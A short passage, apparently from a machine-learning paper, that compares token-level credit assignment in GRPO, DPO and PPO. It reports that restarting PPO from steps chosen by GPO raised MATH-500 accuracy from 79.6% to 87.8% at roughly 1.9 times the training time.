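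GRPO, like DPO, usually gives every token in a response equal credit or blame, whereas PPO multiplies each token's update by an estimate of that token's advantage, usually computed with a second network that predicts future reward. Perfect estimates would put almost the whole penalty in the modular arithmetic problem on the mistake, as TDPO's ideal scores do, but real estimates are much noisier. Restarting from the steps chosen by GPO raised PPO's accuracy on MATH-500 from 79.6% to 87.8%, but training took about 1.9 times as long. Restarting from random steps did almost no better than ordinary PPO, so nearly all of the gain came from choosing the step.
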